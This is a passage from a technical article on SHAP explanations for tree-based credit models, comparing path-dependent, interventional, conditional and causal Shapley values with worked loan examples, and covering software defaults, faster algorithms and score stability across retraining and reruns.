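| Income, then debt | 30.9% | 29.1 points | 5.4 points |

The same score can correspond to a much smaller change in probability near the ends of the scale. Adding 1.212 to the log-odds raises a risk of 1% to about 3.3%. A reviewer could instead read the scores as multipliers of the odds. Debt multiplies this applicant's odds of default by about 3.4 (e^1.212) and income multiplies them by about 1.3 (e^0.269), whichever comes first. This reading is exact, though people who don't work with odds may find it hard to use.

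The SHAP package can also produce scores on the probability scale, but only with the interventional version, according to its documentation. Lundberg and colleagues explain that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for this conversion, so their method uses an approximation for each background case. The resulting scores add up to the probability, which makes a chart easier to read, but they are not exact Shapley values of that probability.

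### Interaction values

A single score per feature hides how much of its effect depends on other features. Interaction values separate out the joint part. For two features, the joint effect is the change in v when both become known, minus the changes when each becomes known alone. In Tree A, using the path-dependent v, this is

0.60 − 0.52 − 0.35 + 0.31 = 0.04.

Each feature gets half of the joint effect, or 0.02. Subtracting that leaves main effects of 0.23 − 0.02 = 0.21 for debt and 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 for income, which add up to 0.29 with the joint effect. The interventional version gives a joint effect of 0.16, four times as large, because the path-dependent v(debt) already reflects that a high-debt borrower probably has a low income. This moves much of the joint effect into debt's own score.

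With more features, the calculation averages such differences over all sets of the other features and produces a table with a row and column for each feature. Each feature's row adds up to its ordinary score. Lundberg and colleagues computed these values by running TreeSHAP twice for each feature, once with the feature always known and once with it always unknown, which multiplies the running time by the number of features.

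Their example was a model of mortality over 20 years, trained on survey data from 9,932 people. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Among people with similar readings, most of the variation in blood pressure's scores came from its interaction with age. A developer can learn a lot from such a pattern, but a full table of pairwise interactions is probably too much for a loan officer to read, since 30 features make 435 pairs.

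### What the software does by default

The version a reviewer sees often depends on a default setting. The SHAP package's function for tree models has defaulted to "auto" since version 0.47, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025. According to SHAP's documentation, this setting selects the interventional version if the developer supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. For the same prediction from Tree A, one developer could therefore report 0.23 and 0.06 and another 0.17 and 0.12, without either deliberately choosing a version.

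By default, the package explains predictions in log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers and in probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests. For the random forests, it returns one set of scores for each class. With two classes, the scores in one set are the negatives of those in the other, because the probabilities add up to 1. A developer who plots the scores for "repays" instead of "defaults" will therefore reverse every bar on the chart.

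The package's standard tool for handling large background datasets also samples them down to 100 rows unless the developer raises the limit. A lender that supplies 50,000 past loans may therefore get scores computed against only 100 of them. Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, the package has recorded a message in the developer's log when it does this, but the person reading the chart is unlikely to see it.

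By default, the package also checks that the scores and the baseline add up to the model's output. This catches some software faults, but every set of scores for Tree A in this section passes the check, so passing doesn't show whether the version, scale or background data suit the purpose.

### Faster algorithms since 2025

Speed used to be a strong reason to prefer the path-dependent version. Comparing m cases with n background cases takes m × n comparisons, which is slow when both run into the millions. In 2023, the PLTreeSHAP algorithm reduced this part of the computation to m + n. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) presents WOODELF, another linear-time method that runs well on ordinary processors and graphics chips. It turns each leaf into a logical rule about which features must be known for a hybrid to reach it. Cases that would take the same turns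 towards a leaf share a pattern and can be handled together, much as the 100 loans above reduced to four comparisons.

On a dataset with 3 million cases to explain, 5 million background cases and 127 features, WOODELF computed all the interventional scores in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics chip. The fastest earlier method on any hardware took 44 minutes. At WOODELF's speed, a lender could use its entire loan book as background data instead of sampling from it.

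The path-dependent version has become faster too. The newer algorithms use another way of averaging over orders, in which every other feature has the same probability p of being known. For our applicant, debt adds 0.21 if income is unknown and 0.25 if it is known, so its expected effect is

0.21 × (1 − p) + 0.25 × p.

Averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 0.23, the Shapley value. With more features the expression is a longer polynomial in p, and Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, finds its average from a few well-chosen values of p. Wettenstein and colleagues show that eight values are enough for an exact result, apart from rounding, when no path contains more than 16 different features. In their tests, eight were also enough in practice for much deeper trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses the same technique and finds that the number of values required doesn't depend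 on how many features the model has in total. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) had introduced an algebraically equivalent method for single-feature scores a few months earlier.

On an ordinary processor, Wettenstein and colleagues' method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP across 12 XGBoost models, with a median of 3.84. The smallest gain was on a small housing model, where both methods took 0.003 seconds for 1,000 predictions. The largest was on a model with 1,000 trees up to 52 levels deep, where the time fell from 8.3 seconds to 0.8. The speed-up was greater for pairwise interaction values, with a median of nearly 13 among the ten models for which TreeSHAP finished in time.

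The new method also corrects a numerical fault in TreeSHAP, which subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel. In very deep trees, the rounding errors build up until the scores no longer add up to the prediction. In the tests, this began beyond a depth of 32. Few boosted credit models are likely to be that deep, but a forest grown without a depth limit could be. Some other fast algorithms have made the problem worse, including Linear TreeSHAP (2022), which reduced the theoretical complexity but proved numerically unstable.

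XGBoost adopted the quadrature method in version 3.3.0, released in June 2026. According to the August release notes for version 3.4.1, the GPU version now handles deeper trees. The SHAP package calls XGBoost's code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models, so its users get the new algorithm when they update XGBoost. Their scores should stay the same, apart from rounding differences, because the value function hasn't changed.

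## Choosing how to treat correlated features

There are several reasonable ways to fill in an unknown feature. They would give the same scores if debt and income were unrelated, but the two have a correlation of 0.6 in the 100 loans, so the scores differ.

### Two meanings of "unknown"

For the applicant with high debt and low income, the interventional version draws the unknown income from all 100 borrowers, which makes v(debt) 0.40. The conditional version draws it only from borrowers who match the applicant on the known feature, which here means the 50 with high debt. Of those, 80% had low incomes:

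v(debt) = 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.52.

So 0.40 is the average prediction if someone wrote "high debt" on every borrower's form and left the incomes alone, while 0.52 is the average prediction for the people who really had high debt. The same reasoning with debt unknown gives a v(income) of 0.35 in the interventional version and 0.50 in the conditional one. The interventional scores are +0.17 for debt and +0.12 for income, as before. The conditional scores are

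debt: half of (0.52 − 0.31) + (0.60 − 0.50) = +0.155

income: half of (0.50 − 0.31) + (0.60 − 0.52) = +0.135.

The table shows them next to the path-dependent scores for Tree A and Tree B. Tree B returns the same four risks as Tree A but splits on income first.

| Version | v(debt) | v(income) | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | 0.40 | 0.35 | +0.17 | +0.12 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.52 | 0.50 | +0.155 | +0.135 |
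| Path-dependent, Tree A | 0.52 | 0.35 | +0.23 | +0.06 |
| Path-dependent, Tree B | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.095 | +0.195 |

The conditional scores are closer together because each feature carries information about the other. Someone with a low income probably has high debt too, so income gets credit for part of debt's effect, and debt for part of income's. Many research papers use "marginal" for interventional and "observational" for conditional.

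### Path-dependent scores mix the two

Each path-dependent row in the table has one figure from the interventional row and one from the conditional row. Tree A splits first on debt. When debt is known, the software follows the high-debt branch and uses the case counts inside it, which gives the conditional figure. When only income is known, the software weights the two debt branches by their overall counts and ignores what a low income implies about debt, which gives the interventional figure. The features swap roles in Tree B, so the ranking reverses.

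Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, show that this is a general weakness. They construct two trees that compute the same function of two features, yet the trees' path-dependent scores rank the features in opposite orders for at least 27% of cases. They chose their numbers so that the first splits of the two trees reduce impurity by almost the same amount, which means training could easily produce either tree and retraining could swap one for the other. Interventional and conditional values are the same for both trees because they depend only on the function the model computes.

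A user had described the same problem earlier in a GitHub discussion titled *TreeSHAP is not exact*. The opening post describes a single-tree XGBoost model whose two features were interchangeable in both the data and the predictions, yet TreeSHAP gave them unequal scores.

In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove that path-dependent scores need not approach the interventional ones, however many cases are counted in the tree. In their simulations with two features correlated at only 0.3, the error of the path-dependent scores stayed roughly constant as the sample grew, while the error of a method that computes interventional values from background data shrank.

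They also looked at real data, using boosted trees on 96 public datasets. They split each model's output into the effects of single features and of feature combinations, from which interventional scores are built. In 33 of the datasets, the path-dependent shortcut gave a size for at least one leading effect that was off by more than 30%. On census data about incomes above $50,000, the full calculation showed that being of prime working age slightly raised the prediction for husbands but not for wives. The shortcut showed no such difference. These comparisons suggest that the problem isn't confined to specially constructed trees, but they cover components rather than finished scores, so they don't show what share of charts would change.

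Path-dependent scores do no better as estimates of conditional values, their original purpose. In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022) generated 10,000 cases with five features correlated at 0.7, a setting in which they could compute the true conditional values. They trained a random forest and scored 1,000 new cases. For each case, they expressed each score's error as a fraction of the true score and added up the five fractions. The total averaged 3.31 for TreeSHAP and 0.90 for their own estimator, which counts the cases compatible with each leaf. TreeSHAP did well when the features were independent but fell behind as the correlation rose. Their estimator is slower, taking about a minute for 1,000 predictions on the census data, while TreeSHAP took three seconds.

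When features are correlated, a path-dependent score therefore has no simple meaning. It blends the model's predictions for altered forms with its predictions for real people with high debt, and the blend depends on how the trees are structured.

### The case for interventional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use causal theory to argue for the interventional version. They distinguish a person's real features from the values entered into the model. Real income and debt may influence each other in unknown ways, but the model's output depends only on the values entered. To measure the effect of one input, one sets it and lets the others vary as they normally do. Setting the debt field to "high" doesn't change the income field, so the incomes should be drawn from all borrowers, not just those with high debt. Because the intervention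 changes the model's inputs and not the borrower, the argument doesn't require knowing how the features affect one another in life.

They illustrate the alternative with two yes-or-no features that always agree and a model that simply returns the first. Conditional values give both features the same score, although the model ignores one of them. The loans show a milder version. Suppose a lender uses Tree C, which splits only on debt and returns 0.52 or 0.10. For our applicant the conditional v(income) is

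0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.436,

which is above the baseline of 0.31 because people with low incomes tend to have high debt. Income then scores +0.063 and debt +0.147. The interventional scores are 0 and +0.21. A loan officer who saw the conditional chart would conclude that the lender's model had held the applicant's income against them, and would be wrong.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this also happens with real data. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional values gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They point out that in a fairness review, an analyst might therefore accuse a model of using a feature that its developers had deliberately left out.

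Their other examples are less well known and in some ways worse. In one, the model returns 100x + y, where x and y are each 0 or 1, and the data contain every combination except both zero, in equal numbers. When x = 1, changing y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but y's conditional score falls from about +16 to about −8. This happens because y = 0 occurs only together with x = 1, so a low y is strong evidence of a high output. The score correctly reflects that pattern in the data, but a reader of the chart would take it to mean that higher values of y lower the model's output, when they raise it.

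Conditional values are also hard to estimate. Tree A's features have two values each, so many borrowers match the applicant on either one. If incomes and debts are exact amounts, there may be no other borrower with the applicant's income and none with the applicant's debt. Learning either feature then leaves only the applicant's own record, so the feature that comes first in each order gets the whole gap, and both features get equal scores regardless of how the model uses them. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting near matches instead, within a tenth or a fifth of a standard deviation. The scores changed with the width of the match, and they found no clear way to choose it.

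### The case for conditional values

Interventional values share a weakness with permutation importance, since both depend on the model's predictions for kinds of people who are rare in the data. Half of the hybrids used to compute the interventional v(debt) combine high debt with high income, but only ten of the 50 high-debt borrowers had high incomes. One more default among those ten would change our applicant's scores as follows.

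| Version | Scores with two defaults (debt, income) | Scores with three defaults (debt, income) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +0.17, +0.12 | +0.19, +0.09 |
| Conditional | +0.155, +0.135 | +0.16, +0.12 |

If one other person defaults, income's interventional score falls by a quarter, even though the applicant has a low income and the prediction stays at 0.60. The conditional score falls by only a ninth. With dozens of features, many hybrids will combine values that never occur together, such as an age of 20 and 30 years of employment, and the model's output for these hybrids may be close to arbitrary.

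In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that treating correlated features as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model. They extend a standard sampling method to estimate conditional values. Janzing and colleagues cite this extension as an example of an attempted improvement that makes the scores worse.

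Both sides offer numerical evidence, but each measures error against its own definition. For a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Janzing and colleagues used that quantity as the right answer in their tests, which almost guaranteed that interventional values would do well. Aas and colleagues judged accuracy by closeness to the "true Shapley values", by which they meant the conditional ones. Such experiments can show how well a method estimates the chosen values, but they can't settle which definition to use.

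A SHAP author explained in the GitHub discussion why no method can both credit only the features a model uses and avoid testing the model on unrealistic inputs. Suppose two features are perfectly correlated and the model uses only one. Its predictions on every case that actually occurs would be the same if it used the other. Finding out which one it uses requires testing it on a combination of values that never occurs. A method that avoids such combinations must therefore divide the credit between the two features.

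Researchers haven't settled on one version. The SHAP documentation cites Janzing and colleagues in support of its interventional option. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard and estimates it with pretrained models for tabular data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial.

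### Loans and genes

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version depends on the purpose. They illustrate the difference with a linear model whose coefficients are 1, 2 and 3. For a case where every feature is one unit above average, the interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3. If the last two features have a correlation of r, their conditional scores are 2 + r/2 and 3 − r/2, which converge as r rises and meet at 2.5 when the features are identical.

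For the "true to the model" purpose, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, an online lending platform. They ranked each applicant's features by either interventional or conditional scores, then replaced the top features with their averages, one at a time, up to ten in all. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. The conditional scores had spread credit to features with little or no weight in the model, and replacing those features barely changed the prediction.

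The result is valid but unsurprising, because in a linear model the feature with the largest interventional score is by construction the one whose replacement changes the output most, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that the test was built around the model, and that the conclusion that being true to the model is best for most applications is as much a value judgement as a finding. The test also involves changes that applicants can't make, such as setting their age to the average. The experiment does show which scores better describe the model's behaviour, which is the relevant test for a loan officer asking why the model returned 0.60.

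For the "true to the data" purpose, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist choosing genes for further tests wants to find every promising candidate, including those the lasso dropped.

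Interventional scores from an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, did about as well as conditional scores. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Someone interested in the data rather than in one particular model can therefore often change the model instead of the scores.

Conditional values can also give credit to a feature that the model never received. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on four features from a US health survey. Body mass index was not one of them, but it still got credit because it correlated with the others. They suggest using this to detect models that rely on stand-ins for a sensitive feature, but note that an ordinary correlation check could also find those stand-ins.

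### Adding a causal order

Janzing and colleagues intervene on the form. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, in a 2020 paper on causal Shapley values, instead ask what would happen if the feature changed in the world and its consequences followed. If low income drives people into debt, then lowering someone's income would also tend to raise their debt, and income should get credit for both effects. The calculation needs an assumption about which features cause which. For our applicant, three different assumptions give three different sets of scores:

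| Assumption | v(debt) | v(income) | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income leads to high debt | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.095 | +0.195 |
| High debt leads to low income | 0.52 | 0.35 | +0.23 | +0.06 |
| Something else, such as illness, causes both | 0.40 | 0.35 | +0.17 | +0.12 |

The assumption in the top row is that changing income shifts debt to the mix seen among low-income borrowers, while changing debt does not affect income. Income's score of 0.195 is then the sum of 0.12 from the model's direct use of income and 0.075 from income's effect on debt.

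The top two rows are identical to the path-dependent scores of Tree B and Tree A. In this small example, the path-dependent version in effect treats the order of the splits as a causal order. But the training algorithm put debt first in Tree A because splitting on debt reduced impurity more, and that is not evidence that debt causes low income.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes giving weight only to orders in which causes come before their effects, instead of averaging over all orders. If income comes before debt, income scores +0.19 and debt +0.10. Two equally informative features may then get unequal scores, which ordinary Shapley values rule out.

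Causal scores suit a lender who has good reason to believe in a particular order, which the 100 loans alone can't provide.

### Compared with whom?

Interventional scores also depend on the background group. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 0.15. An applicant with high debt and high income has a predicted risk of 0.20 and is refused. The lender could compare this person with all 100 past borrowers, as a stand-in for all applicants, or only with the 50 who have low debt and would be approved. The table gives the scores for this applicant and the earlier one.

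| Background group | Baseline | High debt, high income (risk 0.20) | High debt, low income (risk 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 borrowers | 0.31 | debt +0.07, income −0.18 | debt +0.17, income +0.12 |
| The 50 who would be approved | 0.10 | debt +0.14, income −0.04 | debt +0.34, income +0.16 |
| Those approved with the applicant's own income level | 0.10 | debt +0.10, income 0 | debt +0.50, income 0 |

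When the applicant with a predicted risk of 0.20 is compared with all borrowers, a long bar for good income dominates the chart, and the scores sum to −0.11. The chart correctly explains why this person is a better risk than average, but it is baffling as an explanation of a refusal. When the applicant is compared with approved applicants, debt has the longest bar and the scores sum to +0.10, which is how far the applicant's predicted risk is above the average for that group.

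The bottom row of the table follows Sundararajan and Najmi's suggestion to compare a refused applicant with a case that shares the features the applicant can't change. If income is fixed for now, only debt can explain the gap. They admit that this gives people more to think about, since someone has to choose the comparison and everyone who reads the scores has to understand it.

None of these rows is more accurate than the others, so the choice should depend on the question the reviewer has to answer. A fraud investigator deciding which of two alerts to open first may do best with all transactions as the background, while a loan officer explaining a refusal needs the approved group as the background. If a developer changes the background data between two versions of a chart, the bars will change even though the model is the same. Experiments would be needed to find out whether reviewers would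 notice.

The group also has to be large enough. Filom and colleagues note that the mean squared error from sampling is typically inversely proportional to the size of the background data, so halving the typical error takes four times as many cases. When Liu and colleagues cut the background data to 50 cases, at least one leading effect was off by more than 30% in 18 of their 96 datasets. With 100 cases, this happened in nine. They recommend computing the results with, say, 100 cases and again with 200 to see whether they agree. This check is most likely to fail for small groups of approved applicants with unusual features.

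### Grouping correlated features

Much of the dispute disappears if correlated features share one score. In the loan example, a single bar for "debt and income" would show +0.29 in every version, because the versions differ only in how they divide that sum. Interventional and conditional values are the same when the features or groups being scored are independent, and grouping strongly correlated features brings the groups closer to independence.

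It is tempting to compute separate scores and add them up, but this can give a different answer. Imagine that the lender's data hold income twice, as annual salary and as monthly pay. The conditional version now has three features to consider. Debt comes first in a third of the orders and adds 0.21 there. In the rest, some form of income is already known and debt adds 0.10. The scores become

debt: (0.21 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3 = +0.137

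salary: +0.077

monthly pay: +0.077.

Storing income twice has lowered debt's score, which was 0.155 before. The scores of the two income columns sum to 0.153, which is higher than income's original 0.135 and higher than debt's new score. If the software treats the two columns as one feature from the start, the scores return to 0.155 for debt and 0.135 for income.

Amoukou and colleagues say that developers who store a categorical feature as several columns commonly add up the columns' scores. They show that this distorts the scores of both the categorical feature and the other features. In their simulated example, the categorical feature's score often had the wrong sign.

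Duplicate features can make interventional scores misleading in another way. Suppose half of the trees in a forest use salary, the other half use monthly pay, and each tree otherwise matches Tree A. Debt scores +0.17 and the two income columns score +0.06 each. The income scores add up to the right total, but a reader who sees one long bar and two short ones may well conclude that income barely mattered.

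A lender that wants scores for both groups and individual features can use Owen values, which first divide the gap among the groups and then each group's share among its members. In the example with conditional values, debt's score would stay at 0.155 and the two income columns would each have a score of 0.0675.

An algorithm can form the groups by clustering features according to how strongly they depend on each other. In the journal version of their paper, Filom and colleagues reduced 81 features of superconducting materials to 11 groups this way. On a particle-physics dataset, 28 features became 27 groups. How much grouping helps therefore depends on the data, and how correlated features must be before they are grouped remains a judgement. Aas and colleagues also propose explaining predictions by groups of dependent features.

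Grouping features loses detail. A loan officer who sees a single bar for "debt and income" can't tell which of the two to ask about. Grouping works best when the features measure nearly the same thing, such as salary and monthly pay or several counts of recent missed payments, and when the group has a name readers would already use. Debt and income, with a correlation of 0.6, are probably better left separate, with a warning that the split of the contribution between them is uncertain.

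### Choosing by purpose

For reviewing single decisions the argument of Janzing and colleagues seems the stronger one, because the reviewer's question is about what the model did with the facts it received. The objection about rare combinations is a reason to check those combinations, and it doesn't justify giving credit to features that the model ignores. Other purposes call for other choices:

| Purpose | Version | What to check |
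|---|---|---|
| Reviewing one prediction or looking for faults in the model | Interventional, with the people the model normally scores as background | Whether the result depends on combinations with few past cases |
| Explaining a refusal | Interventional, with approved applicants as background | Whether the group is large enough, and whether it should share features the applicant can't change |
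| Learning what each feature reveals about the outcome | Conditional, or a model that shares weight among correlated features | How the conditional values were estimated |
| Tracing how one feature acts through another | Causal | Whether outside evidence supports the assumed order |
| Features that measure nearly the same thing | Score them as one group, then choose as above | Whether the group means something to the reader |
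| A quick look when no background data are available | Path-dependent | Whether the features are close to independent |

A developer who has only path-dependent scores can test them by computing interventional scores for the same cases and counting how often the top feature changes. Fast algorithms are now available, so there is little reason to limit the test to a few hundred cases. Whichever version a lender picks, the chart should name the comparison group beside the baseline, because the bar for the same applicant's debt can correctly be +0.17 or +0.34 depending on that group.

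## Checking whether the scores survive retraining and rerunning

A correctly computed score can change even when the applicant and the prediction stay the same. Retraining can change it because two equally accurate models may rely on different features. Rerunning the explanation software on the same model can also change it if the software uses random sampling. A developer should test for these two causes separately because they need different remedies.

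The loan data show how retraining alone can move a score. Suppose again that the lender stores income twice, as annual salary and as monthly pay. One training run may produce a version of Tree A that uses salary for its income split, and another may produce a version that uses monthly pay. The two trees make the same prediction for every real borrower. For the applicant with high debt and low income, the interventional scores are:

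| Income split uses | Debt | Salary | Monthly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | +0.17 | +0.12 | 0 |
| Monthly pay | +0.17 | 0 | +0.12 |

Each row correctly describes its own tree, but a loan officer who sees only one row can't tell that the choice of income column was arbitrary. This is retraining instability, a change in the scores when the developer trains an equally accurate model with another random seed or other settings. Interventional values, which were the same for Tree A and Tree B, differ here because these two trees use different income columns. Conditional values would be the same for both trees because they rely only on combinations that occur in the data. Features that are similar but not identical can still swap ranks with either kind of value.

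### How boosting can favour one of two similar features

Gradient boosting can turn an arbitrary first choice between correlated features into a lasting difference in their scores. Suppose salary and bonus are strongly correlated and equally useful, and the first tree happens to split on salary. Later trees fit the remaining errors, which contain much less of the signal the two features share, so both are less useful than before. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that salary keeps a slight advantage, which builds up over many trees until salary has most of the credit.

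Salary probably stays ahead because each step fits a tree rather than a straight line. After a tree makes a cut at, say, 40,000, the errors on either side still vary with salary, and further cuts on salary probably fit that pattern better than cuts on bonus do. If each step fitted a straight line, removing part of salary's effect would leave errors that correlate more with bonus, and the next step would use bonus.

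Caraker and colleagues simulated data with five equally important features correlated at 0.9. As they added trees to a single boosted model, the top feature's share of the group's total score grew. When they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the scores, the share stayed flat.

They also compared ways of ranking features for the whole model. They repeated each one 50 times, ranked the features by the average size of their scores, and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of rankings. The average of these correlations is the stability in the table below, where 1 means the ranking never changed. The simulated data had 50 features in ten correlated groups. The Breast Cancer data have 30 measurements of cell nuclei, including radius, perimeter and area, and 21 pairs of these measurements are correlated above 0.9.

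| What the researchers explained | Simulated data, correlation 0.9 | Breast Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 models | 0.958 | 0.376 |
| Best of 200 models | 0.964 | 0.339 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.938 | – |
| Average over 30 models with different seeds | 0.977 | 0.862 |
| Average over up to 30 deliberately varied models | 0.977 | 0.925 |

For the bottom row, they trained 200 XGBoost models with random settings and let each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features. They kept the models that predicted almost as well as the best one, chose up to 30 that used the features differently, and averaged their interventional scores. They call this method DASH.

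The gain on the Breast Cancer data is unusually large. Stability rose from 0.840 to 0.964 on a dataset of superconducting materials, and from 0.969 to 0.978 on California house prices, where the difference was not statistically significant. Scores can also be stable overall while the top of the list, which is the part people read, changes. On the simulated data, the best single model had a stability of 0.958, but its top five features overlapped by only about 0.55 from one repetition to the next, compared with 0.86 for the varied average.

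The poor result for the 15,000-tree model is weaker evidence for the mechanism than Caraker and colleagues suggest. That model was less accurate, with a prediction error of 0.733 against 0.613 for the best of 30 models. Its stability was also 0.017 lower than the best single model's when the features were uncorrelated, almost as large a gap as the 0.020 at a correlation of 0.9, so something other than competition between correlated features must have contributed. The success of averaging doesn't establish the mechanism either, because averaging steadies almost any noisy quantity. The simulation that varied the number of trees is better evidence. The practical finding for developers holds whichever explanation is right. Averaging over separate models made the ranking more stable, while adding trees to one boosted model did not.

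### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Some of this instability is unavoidable, as Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026). They consider three properties that people might want from a ranking of features:

- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that training could have produced.
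- A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The two trees with different income columns are enough to show the conflict. A complete ranking must put either salary or monthly pay higher. Suppose it puts salary higher. If the ranking is stable, salary must also rank higher for the tree that uses monthly pay. But monthly pay has the higher score in that tree, so a faithful ranking must put it above salary. Putting monthly pay higher leads to the same contradiction for the tree that uses salary.

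The general proof is just as short. It assumes only that two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders by score, a condition that Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. They verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

Caraker and colleagues show that the condition holds for correlated features that play the same role in the data, provided that training involves some randomness and has no built-in preference for either feature. Each feature then ranks above the other half the time, so the order of the pair is random. They also prove that conditional values have the same problem if the two features have equal effects on the outcome and the same position among its causes.

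Two features have to be similar in importance as well as correlated before small differences between retrained models can change which one ranks higher. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and retraining never reversed their order.

A developer can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the three properties. The usual chart for one model lacks stability. Scores averaged over many models lack completeness, because interchangeable features get nearly equal scores and should be treated as tied. For salary and monthly pay, a tie is also more informative than ranking one above the other.

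To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features correlated above 0.5, more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the two features in the opposite order from the rest. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

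Requiring only one unstable pair is a lenient test, especially in a dataset with hundreds of pairs, and that pair may rank too low for any reviewer to look at it. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair, although they put the chance of detecting one at about 60% in one passage and 32% in another. Chance can also inflate the figure. A pair that truly reverses in 5% of models would still cross the threshold about 8% of the time, and a dataset with many correlated pairs has many opportunities for this to happen. The survey is a good reason to check any model with a few dozen features, but it doesn't show that 68% of charts are misleading.

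### From whole-model rankings to single applicants

The stability figures and the survey both concern rankings for the whole model, based on scores averaged over many cases, but a loan officer sees the scores for one applicant. The impossibility proof applies directly to those scores if two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders for that applicant, but it does not show how often this happens.

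Caraker and colleagues argue that scores for single cases must be, on average, at least as unstable as whole-model scores, because averaging over cases smooths out some of the variation between models. This is plausible for the size of the variation. But the stability of a ranking also depends on how far apart the scores are, and that gap can be much wider for one applicant than on average. For someone with an enormous debt, debt may rank first in every retrained model, even if debt and income often swap places in the whole-model ranking.

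Their most direct evidence on single cases comes from a simulated lender with 10,000 applications. The data had five income features, including salary, bonus and overtime, with correlations of 0.7, and three unrelated features. Across 25 XGBoost models, 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants had a different top reason for refusal depending on the model used. The top reason switched most often between salary and bonus. Such changes matter where the law requires a lender to state its reasons. The researchers designed the data with several similar features, so the percentage is not an estimate for real lenders, but it shows that the choice of model can change the reason an applicant is most likely to be told.

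### Rerunning the explainer on the same model

Scores can also change when the model stays fixed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied this on four public datasets (two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes). For each dataset, they trained a single decision tree, a random forest, an XGBoost model and two neural networks. To measure rerun variation, they kept the model fixed and explained every test case five times, usually with a new set of 100 background rows each time, which gave ten pairs of runs to compare per case. In a separate test, they kept the explainer's settings fixed and retrained the model.

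They compared the runs by the distance between the two lists of scores, treated as points in space, by whether the same three features ranked highest, and by how closely the full rankings matched, with extra weight on the top places. They judged whether a difference was large using thresholds from simulated random variation. For the top three features, the threshold was so low that any change in the set counted as large.

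Whether the scores looked stable depended on the measure. Almost none of the distances exceeded the threshold for any dataset or model, which suggests stable scores. On the larger credit dataset, however, the top three features changed in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and on how the researchers chose the background rows. The three tree-based models all fall within this range. For the single decision tree with random background rows, the full rankings exceeded the threshold in at least 23% of comparisons. Small changes in the scores can reorder features whose scores are close, and a reader who looks only at the top of the chart will notice the new order more than the small changes that caused it.

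The most striking results come from the neural networks and shouldn't be applied to trees. On the same credit data, one network's leading feature differed in 43% of comparisons. Hwang and colleagues also found that, for several kinds of model, the feature rankings varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

Retraining generally changed the scores more than rerunning did on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, but rerunning changed them more on the two with about 45,000 cases. More training data probably made the retrained models more alike, while the background stayed at 100 rows. A larger background would reduce the effect of rerunning relative to retraining, so these results don't show that a lender with plenty of data can skip the retraining test.

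### What exact TreeSHAP removes

Hwang and colleagues used the same general-purpose methods for every model, including the trees. These methods can introduce randomness through the combinations of known and unknown features they try and through the background rows they use. Lundberg and Lee's exact TreeSHAP algorithm removes the randomness from combinations because it accounts for all of them. Path-dependent scores also avoid the randomness from background rows because they don't use any, so rerunning them on the same model gives the same scores, though these still depend on how the trees happen to be arranged.

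Interventional scores depend on the background rows even when the calculation is exact. Suppose the lender has a very large loan book with the same proportions as the 100 loans and draws a random sample as background. Tree A's average scores for the applicant are still 0.17 for debt and 0.12 for income, but any one sample will contain slightly more or fewer of each kind of borrower. The approximate effects are:

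| Background rows | Typical error in debt's score | Typical error in income's score | Chance that income ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 1% |
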